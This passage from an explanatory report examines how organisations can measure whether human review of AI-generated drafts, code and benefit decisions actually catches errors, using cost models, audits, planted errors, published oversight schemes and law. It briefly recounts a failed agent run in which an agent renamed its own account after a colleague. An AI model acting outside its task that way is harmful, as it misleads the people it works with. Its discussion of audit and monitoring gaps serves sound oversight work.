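The table leaves out lost trust, which is hard to measure in minutes. The patient might phone instead of sending messages, and the pharmacist might start querying every letter from the practice. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey respondent says of a colleague who sends unreviewed AI work, "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person". The extra checking takes time even if the later work is fine.

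Repairing an AI draft before release can take more work than the draft is worth. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria where workers checked AI drafts before sending them out and fixed details that didn't suit local clients. They sometimes abandoned a draft because it needed too much repair. An organisation that times only finished work will miss the hours spent on abandoned drafts.

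### The office's total costs

Suppose each wrong draft that leaves the office costs 300 minutes on average, whether the AI or a reviewer introduced the error. Under the checking-time model, reviewers who spent only 1 minute on each draft would catch about 130 errors. If they raised as many false alarms and introduced as many new errors as before, the monthly costs in minutes would be:

| | No review | 1-minute review | 3-minute review |
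|---|---|---|---|
| Reading drafts | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Reworking flagged drafts, at 10 minutes each | 0 | 3,200 | 4,900 |
| Wrong drafts sent out | 500 | 465 | 295 |
| Cost of wrong drafts, at 300 minutes each | 150,000 | 139,500 | 88,500 |
| **Total** | **150,000** | **152,700** | **123,400** |

The 1-minute review is the most expensive option, even though it would look like a success in the log. It takes 62% less staff time than the 3-minute review, but it removes a net of only 35 errors, which saves less than the reading costs.

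This result assumes that 1-minute reviewers introduce errors into as many correct drafts as 3-minute reviewers do. If the 1-minute reviewers raised no false alarms, their total would fall to 122,300 minutes, slightly less than the current total for 3-minute review. An office that wants to speed up its review therefore needs to measure both the errors reviewers catch and the errors they introduce at the faster speed.

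The totals also don't show whose time is spent. Scrapping the 3-minute review would save the office 582 hours a month but take up another 1,025 hours for patients, doctors and others. A manager whose budget covered only the reviewers would still have a reason to scrap it.

### Break-even error cost

The figure of 300 minutes is a guess, as it would be in most real offices. But the office doesn't need an exact figure to decide whether the review is worthwhile. It can calculate the break-even error cost, the cost per escaped error at which a way of reviewing pays for itself exactly:

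break-even error cost = time spent on review ÷ errors removed on balance = 34,900 ÷ 205 = 170 minutes

If a wrong draft takes more than about 170 minutes to repair, the 3-minute review takes less total time than no review. The office only has to judge whether the actual repair time is above or below that. The 1-minute review breaks even with no review at 13,200 ÷ 35, or about 377 minutes, but the 3-minute review already saves more time at that point, so the 1-minute review never takes the least total time of the three.

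Reviewers' own mistakes make a large difference. If the office could stop reviewers from adding errors to correct drafts, the 3-minute review would remove 300 errors and break even at 116 minutes.

A more accurate AI, by contrast, makes review harder to justify. Suppose the AI error rate fell to 2.5% and reviewers worked as before. They would repair 150 drafts but introduce errors into about 98 others, a net reduction of only about 52 errors. To break even, each error removed would have to save roughly 640 minutes. Below an error rate of about 1.6%, review would add more errors than it removed, so it could not be justified however much time each error wasted.

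Lijo applies the same idea to AI assistance as a whole, using the time saved and the extra escaped errors, or "excess escaped defects", compared with unaided work:

break-even error cost = average minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors in every hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes per error. The assistance is worthwhile if dealing with an error takes less time than that. If AI makes the work slower but more accurate, the assistance is worthwhile if dealing with an error takes more time than the break-even figure. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment's benefits justify its price.

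Lijo's example is the experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that the AI handled badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who ran it, also tested a group that had GPT-4 without an introduction to prompting:

| | Right answers | Average time | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 47 minutes |

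GPT-4 was worth using on this problem only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is only slightly longer than consultants without AI took to do the whole task. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that condition. That doubt seems reasonable, because a client who acts on bad advice could lose months. The introduction to prompting made people faster but also wrong more often, in about the same proportion.

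The figure applies to one problem and an old model. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it were about 25% faster and did better work, so there was no loss of quality to weigh against the time saved.

Many studies don't report the data needed to calculate the extra time spent per error avoided. In the trial where AI made physicians slower but improved their reasoning scores, the published results don't include how many fewer errors they made, so nobody can calculate that figure.

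Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers illustrates how a break-even cost can show that a saving is false. The reviewer with an assumed error rate of only 3% saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but 22.5% of briefs went out with an error. Checking so little would have been worthwhile only if an error cost less than about 95 minutes, but the reviewer's instructions put the cost at 600 minutes.

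The same experiment included a case where review wasn't worth the time. Another Claude model wrote 140 briefs without making any errors of its own. Checking every figure in a brief took 27 minutes, so at 600 minutes per error, a full check would save time only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. After 140 clean briefs, Lijo could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 2.1%. Judged by time alone, review could safely have stopped there, but only because somebody had first checked those 140 briefs.

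### When a few errors cost the most

An average cost per error is misleading if a few errors do most of the damage. Suppose 490 of the office's 500 defective drafts would cost 60 minutes each, and the other 10 would cost 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours. The average is still about 300 minutes:

490 × 60 + 10 × 12,000 = 149,400 minutes

The reviewers catch 60% of errors, so a manager might expect them to prevent 60% of this cost. But suppose 8 of the 10 expensive errors are among the 200 that escape:

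192 × 60 + 8 × 12,000 = 107,520 minutes

That leaves 72% of the original repair time. If the 95 new errors are all minor, the total with review is 148,120 minutes, barely less than the 149,400 minutes of repair needed without review. If only 1 of the 10 errors that take long to repair were among the 200, the total would be 64,540 minutes at the same catch rate.

This could easily happen in practice, because a misspelt name is easier to see than a missing drug interaction. An audit might not reveal the problem either, since a random sample of 300 approved drafts would have only about a 22% chance of including any of the 8 expensive errors. The office would have to look for them directly, for example by auditing every letter about a high-risk drug.

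*Queue & AI* (2026), which models AI-assisted work mathematically, recommends that productivity studies report the full spread of completion times, including later rework, because averages can overstate an organisation's gains when AI only moves work from one person to another.

### Does late repair cost 100 times more?

Software engineers have long claimed that an error costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than early on. The claim sounds plausible because later work may depend on the mistake, and the people who made it may have left or forgotten how the code works. Companies have used the claim to justify spending heavily on early checks.

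In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested whether software issues take more effort to resolve when they are left until later. They examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in what they believed was the largest study of the question at the time. Resolving an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving it soon after it was introduced. They conclude that finding errors sooner is not always worth the investment.

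The result matters for the office because its whole case for review depends on late repair taking much longer than early repair. An error takes 10 minutes to repair before release and is assumed to take 300 afterwards, a ratio of 30. The 3-minute review breaks even when a late repair takes 170 minutes, so it saves time only if a late repair takes more than 17 times as long as an early one. If the ratio were 100, the review would save about 170,000 minutes a month. If it were 5, the office would do better to send the drafts unread and correct the mistakes that came to light, provided none were dangerous.

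But the study measured the effort of fixing software, and most of the 300 minutes in the ibuprofen example went on other things. A doctor can correct the text of a letter as quickly in March as in January, but repairing the error takes more work if the patient has taken the wrong drug in the meantime.

Errors can also multiply before anyone finds them. Suppose the office puts a mistake into a standard letter that goes out 20 times a week. Correcting the template takes the same time whenever someone notices the mistake, but 20 patients need a new letter after one week and 200 after ten. An organisation should therefore estimate its own ratio from past errors and treat a universal figure of 100 with suspicion.

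### Follow-up fixes at a software company

Few organisations record how much work each error causes, so researchers have to look for signs of repair in other data. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

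The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Some other statistical methods also gave smaller estimates.

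The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

If thinner review let more defects through, developers should have had more to repair. He and colleagues checked whether each merged pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same project within seven days. They compared pull requests the company had labelled AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Bug fixes followed the AI-labelled pull requests 5.3 percentage points more often, against a base rate of 45.5%.

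The developers seem to have been busier with everything after an AI-written pull request, not just repairs, so the increase in repairs may not mean that AI-written code needs more of them. The researchers also counted how often the same author opened a pull request for a new feature, which a defect in the earlier code shouldn't cause. New features followed the AI-written pull requests 4.8 points more often. The researchers directly tested the gap between the effects on repairs and new features, and estimated it at 0.3 points, or 0.6 points after 14 days. Both gaps could be chance.

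Any organisation that counts repairs could use a comparison outcome like this. If the invented office found that patients wrote back more often after AI-drafted replies, it could check whether they also wrote more often about unrelated matters, such as repeat prescriptions. If they did, the extra messages wouldn't be good evidence of errors.

The company's other figures don't point to a sudden loss of quality either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But these figures are weak tests of repair costs, because they would miss a bug that a colleague fixed or that surfaced three months later, and a developer's next fix may be unrelated to the last change. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times after adjusting for other factors, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the data can't show whether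 those fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

A count of merged pull requests leaves out how long they took to merge and how much was spent on AI tools, and both rose. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than comparable ones by the same developers. Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the company's two main AI coding tools, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

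### Who pays for reviewing AI-written code

When one person saves time with AI, someone else often has to check the result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had code review experience. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

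Rahman and colleagues use the term reviewability debt for the work that falls to reviewers when a contributor hasn't explained the code, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. Even correct code can carry this debt, because the reviewer still has to establish that it is correct.

Reviewers try to hand the work back to contributors. Two thirds said they wouldn't begin reviewing an AI-written pull request until it had passed its automated tests, and 57% wanted a clear description first. A vague, AI-generated description made 65% more likely to postpone or skip the review. These rules are reasonable, but they also have a drawback. Some reviewers had stopped writing long educational comments on code that looked like unedited AI output, so a newcomer who used AI carefully could lose that teaching because of other people's carelessness.

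These are self-reports, and the researchers recruited some respondents from projects already known to receive code from AI agents, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how common the problem is across the industry. Records of actual reviews are also inconclusive. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review, whereas He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company.

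In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, 187 respondents (18.9%) said that AI had also moved office work to the recipient instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who sent AI text with a note asking the reader to check it for accuracy. People call low-quality AI output that colleagues have to fix "workslop" or "slop".

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' AI use, asked whether people had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Of the 299 who answered, 55% said they had, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's main question about time saved did not count these hours because it asked only about the respondent's own tool. If a tool saves one person two hours a week but takes up 1.6 hours of a colleague's time, the organisation gains only 24 minutes a week.

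These survey figures can help decide where to look, but they're too uncertain to put in a budget. Respondents had to guess which material came from AI, and may have blamed AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it. They also had to estimate hours from memory, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The figures also don't show how much time people spent on colleagues' poor work before AI. Surveys from companies that sell AI training or workplace software deserve extra caution, because a large estimate of wasted time helps those companies sell their products as a solution.

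Logging repairs as they happen would give better evidence. For 230 of the tasks in METR's trial, the data include the time developers spent fixing their code after a colleague reviewed it. According to Lijo, this time was 14.9 minutes when they could use AI and 9.7 when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A simulation of food-benefit payments

Review costs less per error if reviewers know where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates how much an AI system could save by pointing reviewers to likely mistakes. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. A state's payment error rate is the total of its overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or higher must pay at least 5% of their SNAP benefit costs, which could exceed a billion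 dollars a year for some states.

In this system a caseworker calculates the benefit and an experienced colleague reviews the case before any money goes out. The AI compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip, but it doesn't make the decision. The alternative is a statistical model that ranks cases by their risk of error but doesn't show the reviewer where the error might be.

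The simulation uses auditors' records of real payment errors from 2024, but the AI system is hypothetical. The results therefore depend on assumptions about how well the AI and the reviewers perform:

| | Ordinary check of a high-risk case | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | One part of the case, such as earned income | One suspected error |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
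| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |

The AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags are right. On these assumptions, reviewers correct 64% of visible errors, and each correction takes 5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or about 8 minutes of checking. If one in ten high-risk cases contained an error, an ordinary check would take 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 200 minutes per correction. However, an ordinary check might uncover income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, which the AI can't flag.

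Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that threshold, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

The ratio of seven is much less certain than the direction of the result. The ratio fell to 2.8 when Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary checks from 50% to 80%, and to 3.5 when ordinary checks took 5 minutes instead of 10. Even 5 minutes may be an overestimate, because the paper cites a state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes per case. The simulation changes one assumption at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if ordinary checks were both quicker and more successful.

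The result also depends on how often reviewers correct the errors that are flagged. If they corrected 60% of real flagged errors instead of 80%, the combined approach would bring 24 states and districts below the threshold. In this design, reviewers don't search a flagged case any further after checking the flag, so any error that remains is sent out uncorrected.

The costs cover only the reviewers' checking time, not building the AI system, connecting it to state databases or correcting the errors reviewers find. Chohlas-Wood points out that wrong flags could delay payments or lead staff to ask applicants for more documents, and the simulation doesn't measure either effect.

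Because of the 6% threshold, errors have no fixed price. A state at 9% saves almost nothing by preventing one more error unless it can prevent many others as well, while a state just above 6% could save hundreds of millions of dollars with the last few corrections.

### Delay and attribution

Correcting errors also delays other work. Staff who deal with last month's mistakes aren't handling this month's cases, and the effect can be out of proportion to the extra hours. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is:

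time to complete a case = working time per case ÷ (1 − share of time staff are busy)

If corrections take a team from 90% busy to 95%, its workload has risen by less than 6%, but each case takes twice as long to complete because it spends longer in the queue. A remediation budget based only on staff hours will leave out this delay for the people who are waiting.

The remedy for an error depends on where it came from, which may be hard to establish. If the office blamed the AI for all 295 wrong drafts, including the 95 that were right until reviewers changed them, it would overstate the AI's share by almost half and might ask the vendor to fix a problem its own staff had caused. Saving the AI's draft alongside the final version avoids this mistake.

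Finding the cause of an error is harder when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already analysed, the fault came before the step they had identified as decisive. A person who corrected only the visible mistake could leave its cause in place.

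Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough to repair the error in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a reset. Some actions also have effects outside the agent. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent that needed information from a colleague renamed its own account after him, sent its question to someone else and waited for an answer until the run ended. Resetting the agent wouldn't have changed the account name back. A language model did the detailed analysis of these runs, so people should check the findings before relying on the exact numbers.

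### Harms that should not have a price

Some harms shouldn't be counted in minutes. If a wrong dose kills a patient, the hours staff spend on the inquiry don't measure the harm. Converting everything into money can treat patients unequally. If the office valued patients' time at their wages, the same mistake would count for less if it affected a cleaner rather than a lawyer, and the office would have a financial reason to check the cleaner's letter less carefully.

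Totals can also treat unlike harms as equal. The SNAP error rate counts a $100 underpayment the same as a $100 overpayment, but the underpayment may leave a family short of food. An agency that tried only to lower the rate at the least cost would have no reason to look for underpayments first.

An organisation can deal with this by setting a limit on serious errors before it compares costs. The office might decide that no more than one potentially fatal error a year should get past review, rule out any form of review that can't meet that limit, and choose the cheapest of the rest. It would still need to measure the catch rate for potentially fatal errors separately to know whether a form of review meets the limit.

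Some economists would object that a limit is only a hidden price, because wherever the office stops checking, it has decided that preventing one more death isn't worth the extra time. This is partly true, and the calculation can at least make the choice visible. Suppose a second 3-minute reading of every draft would prevent one serious injury every two months and take 1,000 hours for each injury prevented. Managers, clinicians and patients can discuss whether to spend those hours, and whether the same hours would prevent more harm elsewhere, without first agreeing on what an injury is worth.

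## Combining the measures in one evaluation

Each measure leaves something out, so the invented office can't use just one to decide whether to keep, change or drop its review. If it takes them all in a sensible order, it can use some to check the others.

### The order of the work

The hours in this plan assume that an expert takes 6 minutes to judge one version of a reply:

| Step | What the office does | Hours | Does it suit a small team? |
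|---|---|---|---|
| Define a defect | Two experts separately mark the same 50 drafts, then settle their disagreements | 12, once only | Yes |
| Record the AI draft | Software saves the AI's draft and the version that goes out | Almost none | Yes |
| Take a baseline | An expert judges both versions of 100 flagged drafts, without knowing which is which | 20 | Yes |
| Plant errors | Staff add 100 known defects to the queue | 30 | No, it needs volume |
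| Audit approvals | An expert checks 300 approved drafts | 30 | Only to find out whether errors are common |
| Test comprehension | Reviewers answer a question after each of 100 decisions | 10 | Yes |
| Trace costs | Someone follows up 20 escaped errors and adds up the time each one took | 10 | Yes |
| Change one feature | The office compares the old and new review | Varies | Only if the effect is large |

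The definition comes first because every later figure depends on a count of defects. The experts need to agree, for instance, on whether a reply to the kidney patient is defective if it omits the blood test, and on how serious the omission is. If they change the definition halfway through the year, the measured error rate will change even if the drafts don't.

The office can estimate from the baseline alone how many errors its review removes. Reviewers can improve or spoil only the replies they flag, so the expert needs to check only those. Among 100 flagged drafts, the expert should find about 61 that reviewers repaired and 19 that they spoiled, a net gain of 42. With 490 flagged drafts a month, review would remove about 205 errors a month. The estimate could fall anywhere from about 135 to 275 by chance, but even 135 would justify the reviewers' time if each wrong draft takes 300 minutes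 to correct.

The baseline doesn't show how many errors remain, so the office also needs planted errors and an audit. Planting should wait until the baseline is complete because it can change how people review. If reading times or the override rate on real drafts shift when planting begins, the office will know the test has affected the review. The audit should cover the same month as the planting so both estimates of the catch rate apply to the same conditions.

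Each evaluation after the first takes about 100 hours, plus the time for the final step. That is 17% of the reviewers' hours for a month, or under 6% if the office runs it once a quarter. At 300 minutes per wrong draft, the evaluation recovers those 100 hours if it leads to a change that prevents 20 wrong drafts.

A clinic with 200 AI drafts a month can't copy this plan. At the same error rate, it would have 10 defective drafts a month, and 100 planted errors would make up a third of its queue. It would need a year to collect as many drafts as the office gets in about a week. But its reviewers would flag only about 10 drafts a month, so an expert could judge both versions of all of them in two hours. The clinic could also discuss every escaped error it finds and pool its results with other clinics that use the same system.

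### Changing one feature

If the results suggest that reviewers miss errors because they have to open the patient's record in another window, the office could show the record beside the draft for a random half of the drafts. It should change nothing else. If it also gave reviewers an extra minute on those drafts, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

Small improvements take a long time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, the office would need about 350 planted errors for each screen, or 700 in total, which would take seven months at 100 a month. A rise from 60% to 80% would need only about 80 for each screen, so it makes sense to first try the changes that might have a large effect.

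The catch rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to adopt the new screen. Suppose the screen raises the catch rate to 70% with no extra false alarms, but increases reading time to 3.5 minutes per draft. Reviewers would spend another 5,500 minutes a month on reading and rework, and 50 fewer wrong drafts would go out. The change breaks even if repairing a wrong draft that has gone out takes 110 minutes. If it takes 300 minutes, the change saves about 158 hours a month overall, although the office would need another 92 hours of reviewers' time.

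### When the results conflict

Conflicting results are often more useful than consistent ones, because they narrow down the cause of a problem:

| Result | What it suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good comprehension, low catch rate | Reviewers have too little time or can't see the sources | Give extra time on some drafts and the full record on others |
| High catch rate, many false alarms | Reviewers flag too readily | Count new errors and the wrong drafts that still go out |
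| High catch rate, high remaining cost | The serious errors escape | Calculate the catch rate for serious errors alone |
| Fast review, few known errors | The AI is very good, or reviewers approve drafts without checking them | Audit approved drafts |
| Poor comprehension, high catch rate | The errors are easy to spot, or the questions are bad | Plant errors that only someone who understood the draft would notice |
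| High catch rate, little improvement in the final versions | Repairs fail, or reviewers spoil sound drafts | Compare both versions of flagged drafts |

When reviews are fast and few errors are known, the AI may rarely be wrong, or reviewers may be missing its errors. The log and the complaints could look the same in both cases, so only an audit can tell them apart. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and reviewers caught nothing, an audit of 300 approved drafts would find about 15 defects. If the AI were wrong only 0.2% of the time, the audit would probably find one or none.

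Before acting on a conflict, the office should check that it isn't just the result of one month's unusually hard planted errors.

### Published schemes

Several researchers have proposed schemes that cover parts of this evaluation. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, each with an indicator:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted faults that reviewers find without AI |
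| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
| Information | Decision records with missing details |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | How often reviewers record their own view first, and how often they then disagree with the AI |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted faults over time, and the override rate compared with the AI error rate |
| Independence | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest |
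| Power to halt the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

This scheme comes closest to a full evaluation, and most of its indicators are easy to collect. But none of the seven measures false alarms, new errors or the effort spent on repairs, so an office could score well on all seven and still send out more wrong drafts than it would with no review. Having reviewers record their own judgement first also suits benefits decisions better than letters, because a reviewer who had to write a reply before reading the AI's draft would lose most of the time saved.

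Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That would be a fair conclusion in the invented office, where each reviewer gets about 125 defective drafts a month. But a reviewer who has seen only 50 drafts from an AI with a 1% error rate may have had no errors to override, because there is a 60% chance that all 50 drafts were sound.

The template by Gaube and colleagues is more useful before measurement begins. An organisation uses it to record the task and its risks, the AI system's known failures, and who has the authority to do what. The organisation then describes how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene, with separate descriptions for reviewing single outputs, monitoring longer trends and complying with the rules.

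The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. The office could easily have the same problem if reviewers assumed that the auditor would catch whatever they missed. The template includes a place for measurable results, such as lower error rates, but no method for measuring them. Its trials showed that it helps people think through their arrangements, but they did not show that reviewers then catch more errors.

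*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" for companies that use AI to develop AI. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record the type of human review, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects found and their severity. It would also record whether each defect was found during review, between review and use, or later. The company would then report how common defects are and how long they take to find.

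These records would help an organisation trace costs, but they cover only the defects that someone finds. Suppose patients report 20 of the office's 200 escaped errors. The records would then contain 300 errors caught in review and 20 found later, so the catch rate would appear to be 94% when it is actually 60%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that later checks may miss errors and may be worse at finding an AI's errors than a person's.

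They also want companies to compare defect rates under different levels of oversight. That comparison could mislead if the riskiest work gets the closest review, because closely reviewed work might then have more defects than work that nobody read. Randomly assigning work to each level of oversight would avoid this.

Bodkin and colleagues object that the retrospectives reveal problems only after they occur, and that Chan and colleagues don't specify how much automation is too much for a company. An organisation could set that threshold itself, using a limit on serious errors or its break-even error cost. It would still need an audit, because it could easily meet a limit on known errors by not looking for them.

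Where to put the checkpoint is a separate question. Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues, in *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, examine it in an abstract for a November 2026 conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. They used AI to prepare evidence for health technology assessment, in which an agency evaluates a treatment, often to decide whether to pay for it. Experts judged 100 intermediate outputs from 10 cancer-drug scenarios and found 40 errors, 14 of them material. The researchers then compared four arrangements:

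| Arrangement | Errors left | Material errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 14 |
| Review of the final output only | 24 | 1 |
| Review midway through the work | 14 | 0 |
| Review at each critical stage | 0 | 0 |

The researchers decided in advance which kinds of error each checkpoint could reasonably identify and calculated how many errors would remain, without measuring what reviewers actually caught. The results therefore show which errors were within reviewers' reach under those assumptions, not how well reviewers would catch them. If reviewers caught only 60% of the errors within their reach, and had one chance at each, about 30 errors would remain after a final review, 24 after a midway review and 16 after review at every stage.

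The abstract still gives a good reason to check some work before the end, since a final reviewer may be unable to see that an early step left out a relevant trial. But it doesn't show that review at every stage removes all errors, and it gives no figures for false alarms or experts' time. All six researchers work for Evalueserve, an analytics company, so an independent test with real reviewers would be valuable.

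### What the law requires

Important laws in the EU, the UK and California require human involvement in some decisions, but they don't require anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the people responsible must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how accurate the people who check it are.

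Article 14 comes closest to a numerical requirement in its rule for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. According to the text reprinted by DATUREX, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law. It doesn't specify how well the reviewers must perform, and two people with similar training may miss the same false match.

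The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include some decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". It also directs the European Commission to request technical standards without undue delay, and those standards could still explain how to show that oversight is effective.

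In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. People who face a significant decision of that kind have the right to make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights therefore depend on what counts as "meaningful", which ministers can clarify through regulations. The Act doesn't define the term by errors caught, but a measured catch rate would be useful evidence of whether reviewers' involvement was meaningful. An organisation would have trouble arguing that it was if its reviewers approved cases faster than anyone could read them.

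California's Senate Bill 1120 covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also periodically review the AI tool's performance and outcomes. The law sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations the professional must catch, so an insurer could comply without knowing whether its reviewers catch any.

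### Whether review must be proved first

Green (2021) proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green argues that the overseer's job is difficult. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one, and training doesn't remove automation bias. Green thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only on the condition that people will often overrule it.

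He also argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it protects the people who chose the system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The software companies blamed the police investigation. The police chief later blamed it too, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but they hadn't chosen to use the software.

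An office could follow much of this advice by testing its reviewers on old messages before it sends out any AI drafts. The test would show whether they can recognise the AI's errors, but not whether they still will after a year in which most drafts were fine, so the office would have to measure again once the system was in use. If the existing process is worse, waiting for proof may also leave patients with slower or less accurate replies. That is a reason to allow small, closely audited trials while the office collects evidence.

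The main reply to Green is that people are owed some forms of review whatever the catch rate. Someone who loses her unemployment benefit still has a right to be heard, even if referees are poor at spotting software errors. A high catch rate wouldn't settle the matter either, and Green makes the related point that accurate oversight can't justify a system that is unjust even when it works as intended.

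This reply is convincing for decisions about someone's rights or livelihood, but much less so for a letter about opening hours. It also implies a standard that an agency can test. The agency could change one decisive fact in past cases, such as whether the claimant resigned because her employer had stopped paying her, and give the cases to referees. It could then ask them what reason she gave for leaving and see whether their decisions changed. If referees confirmed the software's recommendation in both versions, the agency would have to change the review to give claimants the hearing they are owed.
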